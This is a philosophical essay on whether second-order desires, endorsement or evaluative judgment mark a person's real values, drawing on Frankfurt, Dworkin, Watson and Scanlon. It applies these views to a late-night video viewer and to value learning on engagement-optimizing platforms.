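# Second-Order Endorsement and Identification as Criteria for a Person's Real Values

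## Wanting something and wanting to want it

People often want things they wish they did not want. Philosophers call a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire, and economists and AI researchers call much the same thing a meta-preference. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that such attitudes distinguish the desires that are truly a person's own. Others have since proposed different criteria, such as the person's judgments about what is worth doing, and the debate remains unsettled. It has spread beyond philosophy because people often have to act on someone else's wishes when those wishes conflict.

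A woman is watching short videos on her phone at half past one at night, though she has to get up at seven. She wants to keep watching, and she does. She also wishes she did not want to. She would like to be the sort of person who gets bored at midnight and puts the phone down. Nobody is forcing her to watch, and she knows what time it is and how she will feel in the morning.

Her desire to watch the next video and her desire to sleep are both first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something. The conflict between them is an ordinary one, like that of a dog that wants both a bone and a walk. Her wish to be free of the craving is a second-order desire, because it is a desire not to have a certain first-order desire. It is also different from her desire to sleep. If the battery dies, she can sleep, but if she lies there still craving the phone, her wish not to want it remains unfulfilled.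 If instead the craving vanishes but a neighbour's party keeps her awake until three, that wish is fulfilled even though she gets no sleep.

Frankfurt built his theory on a narrower attitude he called a second-order volition, which is a desire that a certain first-order desire be the one that moves a person to act. The woman might not mind liking the videos, as long as the liking no longer led her to watch them.

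Everything she does with her thumb that night is a first-order reaction, meaning an immediate choice, click, rating or feeling that comes before she considers whether she approves of it. Endorsement is her approval, on reflection, of one of her own desires, reactions or choices. Frankfurt (2005) described the step between the two in his Tanner Lectures. A person notices what she is feeling and can then approve or disapprove of it; she may want to remain the sort of person she finds herself to be, or want to be different. He thought the inner division that makes this possible also impairs a person's capacity for untroubled spontaneity.

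A reaction and an endorsement can agree. On a Saturday, with nothing to get up for and a friend laughing next to her, the same woman may make the same swipes and approve of all of them. So neither the content of a desire nor its strength shows whether she endorses it. People also don't evaluate most of their reactions, so a theory on which a person's values are the things she has endorsed leaves much of her life unclassified. The theory could also count what she would endorse if she stopped to think, but that requires guessing about a judgment she never made.

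Philosophers disagree about whether endorsement is one more desire or a judgment that something is worth wanting. In *Reasons and Passions*, T. M. Scanlon (2002) says that when he wants a second piece of chocolate cake, its taste seems to him to be a reason for eating it, and he can then judge that it is not a good one. Similarly, the next video keeps seeming to the woman like a reason to stay awake, and she keeps judging it a poor one. Scanlon contrasts this with Frankfurt's view that cravings and passions have force but no authority over the person who feels them. If Frankfurt is right and the craving is only a push, an account of her values can leave it out and lose nothing. But if the craving is closer to an opinion she has overruled, as Scanlon's view suggests, it is at least some evidence about what she finds worthwhile, and she could have been wrong to overrule it.

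### Three questions

Someone who says "That isn't the real me" could be answering any of three questions. She could be saying which attitudes are her own, which actions she is responsible for, or what someone acting on her behalf should aim at. Writers often shift between these questions, partly because they discuss all three under the word "autonomy". Some philosophers think the word refers to different things in different debates, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003).

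Scanlon saw at least two reasons for asking whether a desire belongs to someone. We may want to know whether she deserves credit or criticism for it, or we may want to know, as she herself might, what makes it part of who she is. He thought Frankfurt's interest had moved over twenty-five years from the conditions of moral appraisal towards an ideal of psychic health. The two concerns can lead to different verdicts, as in Frankfurt's own case of the willing addict, who is glad of the craving that drives him. On Scanlon's reading, this man is morally responsible for taking the drug because he acts freely, but his will is not free because the craving would have moved him whether or not he welcomed it.

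The late-night videos are a more everyday example. Suppose the woman sleeps through her alarm and a colleague has to cover her shift. The colleague has a fair complaint, and the woman can't answer it by saying she never wanted to want those videos. Any account of which desires are a person's own should not excuse people from whatever they regret.

Scanlon went further, and held that attitudes a person rejects and keeps in check still count when others appraise him. His example is a husband who has no doubt that his wife's feelings matter, but who has to remind himself of them before he commits to a plan because they don't occur to him spontaneously. His wife could reasonably regret this. Scanlon concluded that it would be odd to deny that such spontaneous reactions fully belong to the person. His argument is persuasive about what the wife has reason to mind, but it is much less clear that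 it shows what the husband values. It is more natural to say that he values his wife's feelings and is bad at thinking of them.

The word "identify" is also ambiguous, since identifying with a desire can mean acknowledging it as part of oneself or approving of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy in moral philosophy describes a problem with using either as a test of ownership. Acknowledgement is too weak, because the woman can admit that she is a night-time scroller, just as an addict can admit to being an addict, without this making the habit any more an expression of her self-government. But requiring approval is too demanding, because people do not fully approve of many traits that are authentically theirs.

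Even if all this were settled, it would still be open what someone else should do for her. Medicine has a fairly standard answer for patients who cannot decide for themselves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives it as an order of priority. Doctors and relatives follow an advance directive if the patient left one. If she didn't, they use what they know of her values to try to make the decision she would have made if competent, which is called substituted judgment. If they cannot reconstruct that decision, as with someone who has never been competent, they go by her best interests.

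Knowing a person's values also doesn't by itself entitle anyone to enforce them. If the woman asked her sister at dinner to take the phone away at midnight, the sister has permission to do it. If the sister only guesses that the woman would rather not want the videos, taking the phone may be an intrusion even if the guess is correct. Philosophers distinguish ideal autonomy, which few people if any achieve, from basic autonomy, which almost every adult has and which protects them from unchecked paternalism. The woman still has basic autonomy when she is scrolling at half past one.

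### Clicks or considered wishes

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people value from data such as their choices, ratings and statements, instead of having programmers write the values down. The woman's phone recorded that she watched forty videos, most of them to the end, and tapped the heart on six. Her considered wish may have left only a screen-time limit that she set on Sunday and overrode on Monday. A viewer who loves the videos and one who cannot stop could both behave this way. More nights of the same data would not distinguish them, because the data accurately records her reactions but not whether she endorses them. The system's designer therefore has to decide whether to treat the clicks as signal and the abandoned time limit as noise, do the reverse, or weigh them against each other, and relying on the clicks by default is one of those choices.

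Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compared platforms that optimize for engagement to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may want more chips, or may have been hoping that someone would move the bowl. If the host is wrong, the mistake is assuming revealed preference, the principle that what people choose shows what they prefer. The researchers deliberately set aside the suspicion that platforms sacrifice their users for profit. In their model, the platform's only goal is its users' welfare, but it still goes wrong because it observes only how long they stay.

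The model splits the user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful one. After each video, the thoughtful self still wants more with probability *q*. With probability *p*, the video appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next without deciding anything. If the thoughtful self alone were in charge, the user would watch 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average, and longer sessions would mean a happier user. Because of the impulsive self, she watches another *p*/(1 − *p*) on average after she has stopped getting anything out of them.

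Some invented figures show how much this hides. Suppose each video lasts a minute, and a video the viewer wants is worth two minutes of whatever else she would be doing. One viewer wants ten videos (*q* = 0.9) and drifts through nine more (*p* = 0.9). Another wants eighteen and drifts through one (*p* = 0.5). Both average nineteen videos, so a platform that measures session length cannot distinguish them. Yet the first viewer comes out one minute ahead and the second seventeen. If the platform then makes its videos slightly more compelling, raising the first viewer's *p* to 0.92, she drifts through eleven or twelve, comes out behind, and, if she foresees this, stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues describe this pattern in users whose engagement climbs steadily until they quit "cold turkey".

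Kleinberg and colleagues adopt the perspective of the long-run self and treat its preferences as the person's "actual" ones, an assumption their model cannot justify. Few readers will object in the case of potato chips, but one could do similar mathematics after deciding that the impulsive self knows what is fun and the long-run self just gets in the way. The long-run self's preferences are also not quite the same thing as endorsement. They look further ahead, but they are still about videos and time, while the woman's wish is about her own wanting.

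### Four tests for a criterion of real values

Anyone who thinks the woman's considered wish should prevail needs to explain why, and how to recognise such wishes in general. Most objections to such accounts come down to four demands. A criterion of a person's real values should explain why the attitudes it picks have authority, stop at a point that isn't arbitrary, avoid picking the wrong attitudes, and yield something more unified than the raw reactions it replaces.

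The authority of a higher-order desire is the hardest thing to establish. "Higher-order" is a spatial metaphor, and a desire about a desire seems to be one more desire with an unusual object, so it is unclear why it should represent what the woman really wants any more than the craving does. One might reply that her wish is calmer, or that she has held it longer. But then its authority comes from calm or persistence, and each needs its own defence, since people can be calmly wrong about themselves for decades. Critics of endorsement add that what people conclude on reflection is often a rationalization. Some philosophers answer that the authority comes from the reasoning behind the wish, but they then need an account of good reasoning. A designer choosing between clicks and considered wishes might get by with less than a theory of the self, but would still need some reason to choose one over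 the other.

The criterion also faces a regress problem: if a desire needs endorsement from a higher one to be a person's own, the higher one seems to need endorsement too. The woman wishes she did not want the videos, but she may suspect that she picked up that wish from articles about productivity, and disown it in turn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), stopping the regress seems to require an attitude from which nobody could be alienated, and people seem able to distance themselves in thought from every part of their minds, including their rational reflections. The one plausible exception is the desire to govern oneself. Even if everyone has this desire, it does not help, because a desire that lies behind every action cannot be used to distinguish the actions a person governs from those she does not.

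Philosophers also test a criterion against cases. It may include attitudes that it should exclude. A manipulator could brainwash someone into endorsing a motive, and her endorsement would be as sincere as anyone's. Some philosophers respond by adding conditions on how the endorsement came about, but it is hard to separate good histories from bad ones without relying on the idea of self-government that the criterion was meant to explain. A criterion may also exclude attitudes that it should include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy gives the example of a woman who concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption but cannot recognise herself in doing so. Her considered judgment conflicts with what seems most her own. Something similar could be true of the viewer who is still watching videos at half past one in the morning, if they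 are the only part of the day that she has to herself and her wish to stop is mostly guilt. This test depends on people's independent sense of which answers are wrong, and they do not always agree about cases, so failing on one disputed example weakens a criterion but does not refute it.

Unity is the easiest to measure. Reactions conflict and shift, and much of the appeal of endorsement is the hope that what people approve of on reflection is more consistent. If the woman approves of her late nights each Saturday and is ashamed of them each Monday, a value learner that switches from her clicks to her endorsements still has an inconsistent record. Unity here includes both agreement at a given moment between what moves her and what she thinks of it, and consistency over time. It need not be complete. People can abandon plans and act out of character and still govern themselves, so her endorsements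 should be compared with her reactions, not with a perfectly consistent person. A criterion could also pass too easily by discarding every reaction that didn't fit. Her values would then look consistent only because the criterion had left out whatever she gets from the videos.

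## Frankfurt's account of 1971: desires about desires

Most later accounts of endorsement start from Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), an essay mainly about what a person is. Frankfurt objected to the philosopher P. F. Strawson's use of the word "person" for any type of being with both a mind and a body. He thought this let in far too much, since a dog has both. He wanted to keep the word for whatever we find most important and most problematic about ourselves. On his view, a member of another species could in principle be a person, and some human beings might not be.

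Frankfurt proposed that persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their wills. Other animals have desires and make choices, and some seem to deliberate. As far as he could see, only humans also want to have different preferences and purposes from the ones they have.

### The desire that wins

Frankfurt pointed out that we learn very little from hearing that someone wants something. The woman with the phone may want to sleep without feeling anything in particular, without being aware of it, or while sincerely believing that she doesn't. She may also want other things far more. He counted all of these as wanting, and in a footnote he said the same of wants about wants. So a second-order desire can be unconscious, and people can be mistaken about which ones they have. If she tells a friend she wishes she didn't want to watch, this is good evidence about her second-order desires,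 but the friend could still reasonably doubt it.

Frankfurt defined the will more narrowly. A person's will is the first-order desire that moves her to action, or would move her if she acted. He called such a desire "effective". Desires that merely incline her are not her will, and neither are her intentions. If she intended to put the phone down at midnight but is still watching at 12:01, her will is to watch. This is an odd use of the word, since most people would say that she lacked the will to stop. On this usage, the phone's log of her evening is a rough record of her will. It shows what she did, but not whether she was moved by enjoyment or by dread of the next morning.

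### A physician who wants a craving

Frankfurt used an unusual case to distinguish wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. A physician who treats narcotics addicts thinks he would help them more if he understood what it is like to want the drug, so he wants to have that desire. He wants to feel some real inclination to take the drug, not just the sensations that go with it. But he doesn't want to take it, and before the craving arrives he may sensibly arrange things so that he can't. If a colleague gave him the drug now, she might not satisfy any desire he has.

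The physician therefore wants to want the drug but doesn't want the drug itself. His second-order desire doesn't show that he has a first-order desire for the drug, and it has no bearing on what he wants his will to be.

A man may instead want his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him. This is a second-order volition, and Frankfurt argued that such a man must already want to concentrate, because he could not coherently want a desire he lacked to move him. If he reads the football scores rather than working, he still has the desire he favours, but his volition has failed because that desire did not move him.

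The inference is open to doubt. Frankfurt admitted one possible exception, an admirer who wants to be moved by whatever desire moves his hero, without knowing what it is. More ordinary cases raise the same doubt. A man who feels nothing for his stepson may want affection to govern how he treats the boy. Frankfurt could reply that this man only wants to acquire affection and plans to let it guide him once he does. But in that case people can form second-order volitions only about desires they already have, and a criterion of real values based on those volitions will miss the things they hope to come to care about.

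The woman has both kinds of wish. Her wish to be someone who gets bored at midnight is like the physician's, because it concerns which desires she has. She also wants her desire for sleep, which she already has, to determine what she does tonight, and that is a second-order volition.

### The wanton and the three addicts

For Frankfurt, second-order volitions make someone a person, and second-order desires like the physician's are not enough. He called this use of the word "person" "somewhat arbitrary", since a creature with second-order desires but no second-order volitions would still differ a good deal from an animal. He called an agent without second-order volitions a wanton. Wantons include all nonhuman animals that have desires, very young children, and perhaps some adults. Ordinary adults also sometimes act wantonly, when they follow a desire about which they have no second-order volition.

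A wanton may reason well about how to get what he wants, weigh one course against another, and put off a pleasure for a larger one. But he never considers whether his desires are worth having, and he doesn't care which of them turns out to be strongest. Frankfurt concluded that being a person is a matter of will rather than reason, although one needs reason to become critically aware of one's will.

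Frankfurt illustrated the difference with addicts who share the same physiological condition and the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it, but always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be his will. The wanton addict may have the same two first-order desires, but it never occurs to him to prefer that either one should win. Frankfurt was reluctant even to call him neutral, because that would suggest he had compared the desires and found them equally acceptable. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if his craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it.

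Frankfurt needed a definition of free will to judge these cases, and he based it on an analogy with freedom of action. Freedom of action is, roughly, the freedom to do what one wants to do, so freedom of the will is the freedom to have the will one wants. Either can exist without the other. An animal may be free to run in any direction without having free will. A woman who doesn't know her door has jammed has lost some freedom of action, but she can still decide as freely as before whether to go out.

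| | What he wants to do | Which desire he wants to win | Is his will free? | Does he take the drug freely, and is he responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | Take the drug; also refrain | The desire to refrain | No, because he does not have the will he wants | He takes it against his will; Frankfurt gives no explicit verdict on responsibility |
| Wanton addict | Take the drug; perhaps also refrain | Neither; he has no preference | No, but only "by default" | Frankfurt gives no explicit verdict |
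| Willing addict | Take the drug | The desire to take it | No, because the craving would win whatever he wanted | He takes it freely and may be morally responsible |

Frankfurt thinks the willing addict can be responsible without having a free will, because the man's addiction and his own wish to be moved by the craving both make it move him. He therefore can't complain that his will was forced on him. Frankfurt concluded more generally that people can be responsible for what they do even if they couldn't have done otherwise.

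Frankfurt did not carry the argument through for the unwilling and wanton addicts. He held that people are responsible for an action only if they did it freely. The unwilling addict can say that he takes the drug against his will, so it seems to follow that he is not responsible. The wanton addict's responsibility is less clear. Frankfurt held that acting from the will one wants is sufficient for acting freely. The wanton can't meet this condition, but Frankfurt didn't claim that it is necessary. If it were, adults could escape blame for their wanton actions by never thinking about their motives, which is hard to accept.

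### Whose craving is it?

The unwilling addict says that the force driving him to the drug is not his own. Frankfurt thought this was meaningful, though he accepted that it is literally false, since the craving is in the addict's own mind and he is doing something he wants to do when he gives in to it. By forming a second-order volition, the addict sides with his desire to refrain, making it "more truly his own", and withdraws from the craving. Frankfurt called this identification. It then makes sense for the addict to say that the craving overpowers him, and to count giving in as his own defeat. The wanton can't win or lose in this way, because on Frankfurt's view he has no identity apart from his first-order desires.

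The unwilling addict has never managed to refrain, so he takes the drug as regularly as the willing addict does. But on Frankfurt's account, the unwilling addict's own desire is to refrain, while the willing addict's is to take the drug. This is a strong claim, because it implies that everything a person does about a matter over many years could conflict with the desires that are most truly her own. It also explains why the account appeals to people who doubt that clicks show what someone values.

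The authority problem arises when Frankfurt moves from what a man's second-order volition favors to what the man himself favors. Frankfurt gave little reason why forming a volition counts as taking a side when having a craving doesn't. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, objected that Frankfurt nowhere explains what makes the higher-level verdict binding on the lower desire. The addict example makes this problem easy to overlook because the addict suffers and struggles, and most readers already think he would be better off without the drug, though Frankfurt's theory doesn't depend on any of this.

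Identification can also fail. If a person can't resolve a conflict among her second-order desires, she may have no preference about which first-order desire should be her will. Frankfurt thought that in severe cases this destroys someone as a person. Either she becomes unable to act, or her will keeps operating without her participation and she watches it like a bystander. He also noted that people can form desires of a third order and higher, though he thought a decisive commitment ends the series.

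### Preferences of any kind, from anywhere

Frankfurt put almost no conditions on what a second-order volition can be. He said in a footnote that it need not express a moral view, that people can form one capriciously and without serious thought, and that it is evaluative only in the sense that it is a preference. Suppose an accountant keeps breaking off from his work to write poems, but wants his ambition to become a partner to be what moves him. On the 1971 account the ambition is more truly his own, whether he has thought about this preference for ten years or picked it up last week from a colleague he wanted to impress. The account has no counterpart to Scanlon's idea that a person can judge a desire to rest on poor reasons. The accountant only has to want his ambition to move him, even if he doesn't think poetry is worthless.

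Frankfurt was just as permissive about where volitions come from. He thought his theory was neutral about determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens, because those causes might also determine who has the will they want. He did attach some importance to how a person's will comes to match her volitions. She exercises free will in securing the match, and she may feel that she lacks freedom if she realises that the match is only a happy accident. But he set no similar requirement for how she came to have those volitions, which leaves the account open to objections about people who have been manipulated into endorsing a desire.

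Frankfurt considered a case in which someone deliberately turns the willing addict into an addict. He answered that both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking, though neither is solely responsible. He compared them to two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment, each unaware of the other. Either flick would have been enough, so neither person can claim only half the responsibility. The comparison works if the other party supplied only the craving. It is less clear what to say if the other party also supplied the addict's delight in the craving, because the addict's own contribution was wanting the craving to win.

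### Three viewers with the same history

Suppose three women each watch forty videos on the same night. The first wants her desire to sleep to win, but it doesn't. The second has never wondered whether she wants to be someone who does this. The third loves her late nights and would be sorry if the videos began to bore her. The platform has the same record for all three. Frankfurt's account distinguishes them and gives a reason to treat the record as misleading about the first woman but not about the third.

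The wanton viewer and the contented one would be the hardest pair to tell apart in practice. Frankfurt insisted that people don't have to form second-order volitions deliberately. Some people are naturally kind when they want to be kind, without forethought or effort at self-control. So a viewer on a relaxed Saturday could have a volition in favour of watching without ever having put it into words. But a wanton viewer would also watch happily and have nothing to say on the subject. Frankfurt offered no test for which of them has an unspoken volition. Asking them wouldn't settle it, because the question might prompt the wanton viewer to form a volition on the spot.

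The late-night viewer also differs from Frankfurt's addicts in that she could resist her craving. If a fire alarm went off, she would put the phone down. So she may have been free to have the will she wanted but failed to have it. It is unclear what follows about the shift her colleague had to cover. She watched against her second-order volition, so she doesn't meet Frankfurt's stated condition for acting freely. If nothing else could make her action free, she would not be responsible for staying up, and the colleague would have no complaint. The better conclusion is that the condition is incomplete, because Frankfurt described people who can't resist and people who don't want to, but not the many who could have resisted and didn't.

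### Dworkin's version

Gerald Dworkin had published a similar proposal a year earlier, in his 1970 paper *Acting Freely*. Scholars often treat the two as a single theory, which John Christman calls the "DF model" in his 1988 survey, *Constructing the Inner Citadel*. Samantha Vice, in *Personal Autonomy: Philosophy and Literature* (1999), describes Dworkin as building on Frankfurt. This is plausible for Dworkin's later work but can't be true of *Acting Freely*, which came out before Frankfurt's essay.

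Dworkin's best-known formulation, in *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), requires that a person identify with what motivates her and that this identification have what he called procedural independence. The influences that led to the identification must not make it alien to her, so a full theory has to separate influences that undermine people's capacity for reflection from those that improve it. Frankfurt had no such requirement, and *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) accordingly classifies his theory as "structural" and Dworkin's as "procedural". If the woman decided after a conversation with her sister that she wanted to stop, Dworkin would ask what kind of conversation it had been, whereas for Frankfurt it would be enough that she now had the volition.

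Frankfurt's question can arise about a single action, such as one evening's scrolling, but Dworkin was assessing a way of living, which he thought could only be judged over extended stretches of a person's life. This created a difficulty for him, because someone can identify with a desire, reject it and then identify with it again, as the woman does between Saturday and Monday.

By his 1988 book, Dworkin had dropped the requirement that a person's second-order identifications match her motives. He focused instead on her capacity to ask whether she identifies with the reasons for which she acts. He argued that brainwashing attacks this capacity, and not just particular identifications. Vice objected that someone could have the capacity, never use it, and still count as autonomous while exercising no real control over the course of her life. The change also made the theory less useful for finding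 out what a person values. The woman, like almost any adult, can ask herself at half past one whether she identifies with her wish to keep watching, but her sister and the platform can't learn from this what her answer would be.

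## Watson's alternative: valuing as against desiring, 1975–1987

Frankfurt and Dworkin both looked for a person's own desires by asking how she regards her desires. In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) thought that people making a decision usually ask the simpler question of what is worth doing. He identified a person's values with her answers to that question. On his account the woman with the phone values a night's sleep because she judges it better than more videos, whether or not she has any opinion about her craving.

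Watson started from the familiar idea that people are free to the extent that they can get what they want. On this view, a kleptomaniac's theft seems as free as anybody else's, because someone who steals intentionally must have been able to steal. Watson replied that "what he most wants" can mean either the object of his strongest desire or what he values most. A kleptomaniac who sees no good in stealing gets the object of his strongest desire, but his own motivation prevents him from getting what he values.

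### Two pictures of reason

Watson thought this could happen only if people's motives come from independent sources. He took this idea from Plato and contrasted it with a view he associated with David Hume, that reason discovers facts and works out how to satisfy desires but supplies no motives of its own. For Plato, reason also judges what is good, and these judgments move people to act. People who think something is good already want it, but they can also want things they don't think are good.

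Watson illustrated the difference with decision theory, which scores an action by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose, using invented figures, that the woman gives another hour of videos a value of 4 and sleeping through her alarm a value of −10, and that the extra hour adds a 50% chance of oversleeping. The hour scores 4 − 5 = −1, so she should stop. On the Humean picture, reason calculates the score, but her desires set the 4 and the −10. If the craving grows until the hour counts for 8, the score becomes +3 and the same reasoning favours watching. On the Platonic picture, reason also sets the 4 and the −10, so a stronger craving changes the score only if it changes her opinion of what the hour is worth.

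A Humean could answer that the figures should come from her settled preferences, not her momentary craving. But he would then have to explain, without appealing to her judgment of what is good, why settled preferences take precedence.

Watson concluded that having a desire doesn't by itself give a person a reason to act on it, or even make her think she has one. He wrote that desires are "mute on the question of what is good". His view on this was closer to Frankfurt's than to Scanlon's. Watson allowed that most emotions are different, since someone who feels resentment, for example, already has beliefs about what another person did and some view of its worth.

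### Wanting without valuing

Many philosophers treated wanting and valuing as the same thing, so Watson needed examples of people wanting what they do not value. He described a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees anything good in what they want to do. The drowning has no value for the mother, not even a small value outweighed by that of her child's life.

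Such urges pass quickly, but Watson thought a person could be just as estranged from a lasting desire. He imagined a man who believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and compared him with a celibate who thinks abstinence will make his life most fulfilling. The celibate sees some value in sex but more in abstaining, so he counts his abstinence as a loss, though perhaps a small one. The man who blames the devil doesn't think he has lost anything. Both men abstain, so an observer could not tell from their behaviour alone which of them had made a sacrifice.

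One objection is that every frustrated desire causes some discomfort, which gives the person a reason to satisfy it. Watson accepted this but pointed out that the discomfort is only a reason to get rid of the desire, which a cold shower might do just as well. He also conceded that the man who thinks sex is evil might have to admit that it would be pleasant, so cases in which someone sees nothing good in what she wants may be rare.

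Much more often, a desire is out of proportion to the value a person places on its object. The woman may think the next video worth something, but she craves it far more than that opinion justifies. Someone inferring her values from her clicks would be right to include the videos, but would give them too much weight. It would be wrong to give the mother's urge any positive weight.

Watson held that these wants differ from values in their source, which can't be identified from their content. A person may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished or because eating is pleasant, and a single wish to eat may have all three sources. So a complete list of the things someone wants would not show which of them she values.

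### Appetite and upbringing

Watson rejected the reading of his theory on which reason is the real person and appetite an intruder. He argued that some activities have value for people only because they have appetites. People value eating when food appeals to them, and a creature without any erotic feeling would find sex grotesque. People also value having these appetites, as well as indulging them. Otherwise it would be hard to explain a eunuch's sorrow, or people's unease at imagining a life in which tasteless capsules supply all nourishment and nobody is ever hungry. Watson thought that what people do from appetite may well be the most worthwhile part of their lives.

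His account therefore doesn't require the woman to disown her taste for the videos. If she would be sorry to lose it, she values having it, and she can consistently regret how much sleep she loses because of it.

A sense of duty may not express a value at all. Watson's example is a person who feels guilty at the thought of moving away from her family, although her reluctance comes only from her upbringing and not from any present judgment about what she should do. Another person may still feel averse to divorce after he no longer sees any justification for staying married. These attitudes can easily be mistaken for values, because people express them in moral language and feel guilty when they act against them. For Watson, they are no more valuations than hunger is. Someone with a puritan upbringing may judge that sexual pleasure is worth pursuing and still feel ashamed of it.

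The same could be true of the woman's wish to stop watching. If it is only a remnant of her parents' views about idleness, and she wouldn't defend it on reflection, it is not one of her values, though Frankfurt's account would still let it count as one.

Watson's contrast between upbringing and judgment is clearest when the two disagree. But upbringing also forms people's judgments, and he gave no way to distinguish a person's own judgments from those that others instilled in her. Watson (1982) later raised this problem for Frankfurt in the collection *Free Will*, which he edited, by asking about the contented citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. He admitted in a note that the problem applied equally to his own essay.

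### Two systems

Watson distinguished a person's valuational system from her motivational system. Her valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with her factual beliefs and probability estimates, yields her judgments of what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system is the set of considerations that move her to act. She is a free agent to the extent that she can act on these judgments, and an action can be unfree because the two systems may not coincide.

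What a person values and what he wants must overlap a good deal, however, because valuing something involves wanting it. If a man says he values the company of his old friends but has never felt any inclination to see them when he could, this counts against his claim. So Watson didn't simply take people's word about their values over their behaviour.

Watson admitted in a footnote that the distinction between valuing and desiring doesn't separate weakness of will from compulsion. Frankfurt's theory had the same gap. Watson returned to the problem in a later paper, which Christian Perring (2008) summarises in his review of Watson's *Agency and Answerability*. On this view, a weak-willed person falls short of the self-control that others can reasonably expect of her. The woman's colleague could then fairly complain about the missed shift, since it is reasonable to expect an adult to put down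 a phone at midnight. But a platform couldn't classify her as weak or compelled just by measuring her craving, because the distinction depends partly on what people may expect of one another.

### Actions before desires

Watson objected that a second-order volition is only one more desire, and he also thought that Frankfurt had the order of explanation backwards. Frankfurt seemed to imagine an agent who finds herself with some desires and then decides which one should move her to act. Watson observed that people often come to value a course of action they had no previous desire to take. A man hears that his neighbour needs someone to drive her to hospital on Tuesdays, judges that he should do it, and only then wants to. His good reason to drive her also gives him good reason to want to act on this desire rather than on his wish to stay in bed, so his second-order volition follows from his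 judgment about driving.

Watson's view helps with a hard case for Frankfurt, the man who feels nothing for his stepson. Watson could say that the man already values treating the boy with affection, and that his wish to feel affection follows from that.

The late-night viewer's wish to be bored by midnight fits Watson's account less neatly. Her reasons for going to sleep explain why she wants her desire for sleep to win, but not why she might mind the craving to keep watching even on a night when she resists it and sleeps well. Watson could reply that she also values being free of the craving. But this would be a judgment about one of her own desires, like the judgment that it is good to have an appetite for food. He claimed only that evaluations are "in general" first-order, and his own examples include exceptions.

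### What nobody can disown

Watson called a person's valuational system her standpoint, the point of view from which she judges the world, and argued that she cannot coherently dissociate herself from all of it. To dissociate herself from a principle is to repudiate it, and a principle she sincerely repudiates is no longer part of the system. She also needs some other principle or end as a basis for repudiating it. She might give up ambition, for example, because she now cares more about her family. If she repudiated everything at once, she would have no standpoint left and, Watson thought, no identity as an agent.

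The argument bears on the worry that people can distance themselves in thought from any part of their minds. Watson could agree that they can do this with each of their values in turn, as long as they don't do it with all of them at once. But the argument doesn't show that any particular value is secure, or that the values a person keeps are good.

It also doesn't show that she has a single standpoint. Watson accepted that people can face ultimate conflicts, and questions on which they don't know what to think. He was inclined to say that if the split is severe enough, having more than one standpoint amounts to having none. The woman who approves of her late nights on Saturday and condemns them on Monday is far from that point. But if her judgments really do conflict and she has no further view that settles the matter, then on Watson's account her values on that question are indeterminate,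 and there is no hidden answer to find.

### Judgments made in a cool moment

Watson found it hard to define valuing in other terms. He couldn't define it by behaviour, because a person is disposed to pursue what she merely desires as well as what she values. He suggested instead that her values are the principles and ends she would set out, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

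The reference to a cool moment guards against judgments that a desire has temporarily influenced. At half past one the woman may sincerely say that one more video is worth it, and at noon the next day find this absurd. Watson distinguished such judgments from valuing something only when one has an appetite for it. A person who isn't hungry can still agree that eating is worthwhile when one is. Similarly, if the woman agrees at noon that watching late is worthwhile on nights when she feels like it, she values it, but if she only ever says so with the phone in her hand, her judgment is probably a product of the craving.

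The word "articulates" causes more difficulty. Watson conceded that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have coherent life plans and worked-out conceptions of the good. He claimed only that everyone has some long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend. That leaves out many values. A man may have spent forty years putting his brother first without ever thinking of this as a principle, and he might defend it badly if challenged.

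Critics have also attacked the qualifications that Watson built into the definition. Chandra Sripada (2015), in *Self-expression*, imagined a man with a puritan upbringing who judges, even when calm, that sex is sinful. Only a moment of raw lust might make him realise where he truly stands. Sripada also argued that "non-self-deceptive" most plausibly means that the judgment reflects the person's real self, which is what the definition was supposed to explain. The second criticism is hasty, because there are other signs of self-deception, such as avoiding evidence or changing one's story when it becomes costly. The puritan example is harder to answer, but Sripada assumes that the man's own view is not the one he has always held. Someone else could reasonably say that the man does value chastity, even if his upbringing led him to value it.

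Sripada would replace judgments with cares. Someone who cares about a thing wants it for its own sake, wants to go on caring about it, tends to judge it favourably, and would feel some loss if they stopped caring. The devoted brother can meet these conditions without a theory of the good life.

In *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, Adrian Piper objected to Watson's use of the word "defensible". She argued that calling an end defensible doesn't make it so, and that Watson didn't say to whom, or under what conditions, a person must be able to defend it. Unless this is specified, nothing prevents someone from counting nights spent howling at the moon as part of the good life. The objection is strong if a person's values are supposed to be justified, but it matters less if the aim is only to find out what they are, since a man who calmly holds that howling is the best way to spend a life does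 seem to value it.

### Taylor's strong evaluation

Charles Taylor agreed with Frankfurt that persons evaluate their own desires, but he thought that only a certain type of evaluation made them persons. In *Responsibility for Self* (1976), which Watson later reprinted in *Free Will*, Taylor described a "simple weigher" who puts off lunch so that he can swim first. He wants both and delays eating only because of how the day is arranged. A "strong evaluator" also judges desires as noble or base, courageous or cowardly, integrated or fragmented. He might refuse to run from danger because running would be cowardly. No change in his circumstances would let him give in to the fear and still lead a courageous life, because part of being courageous is withstanding such impulses.

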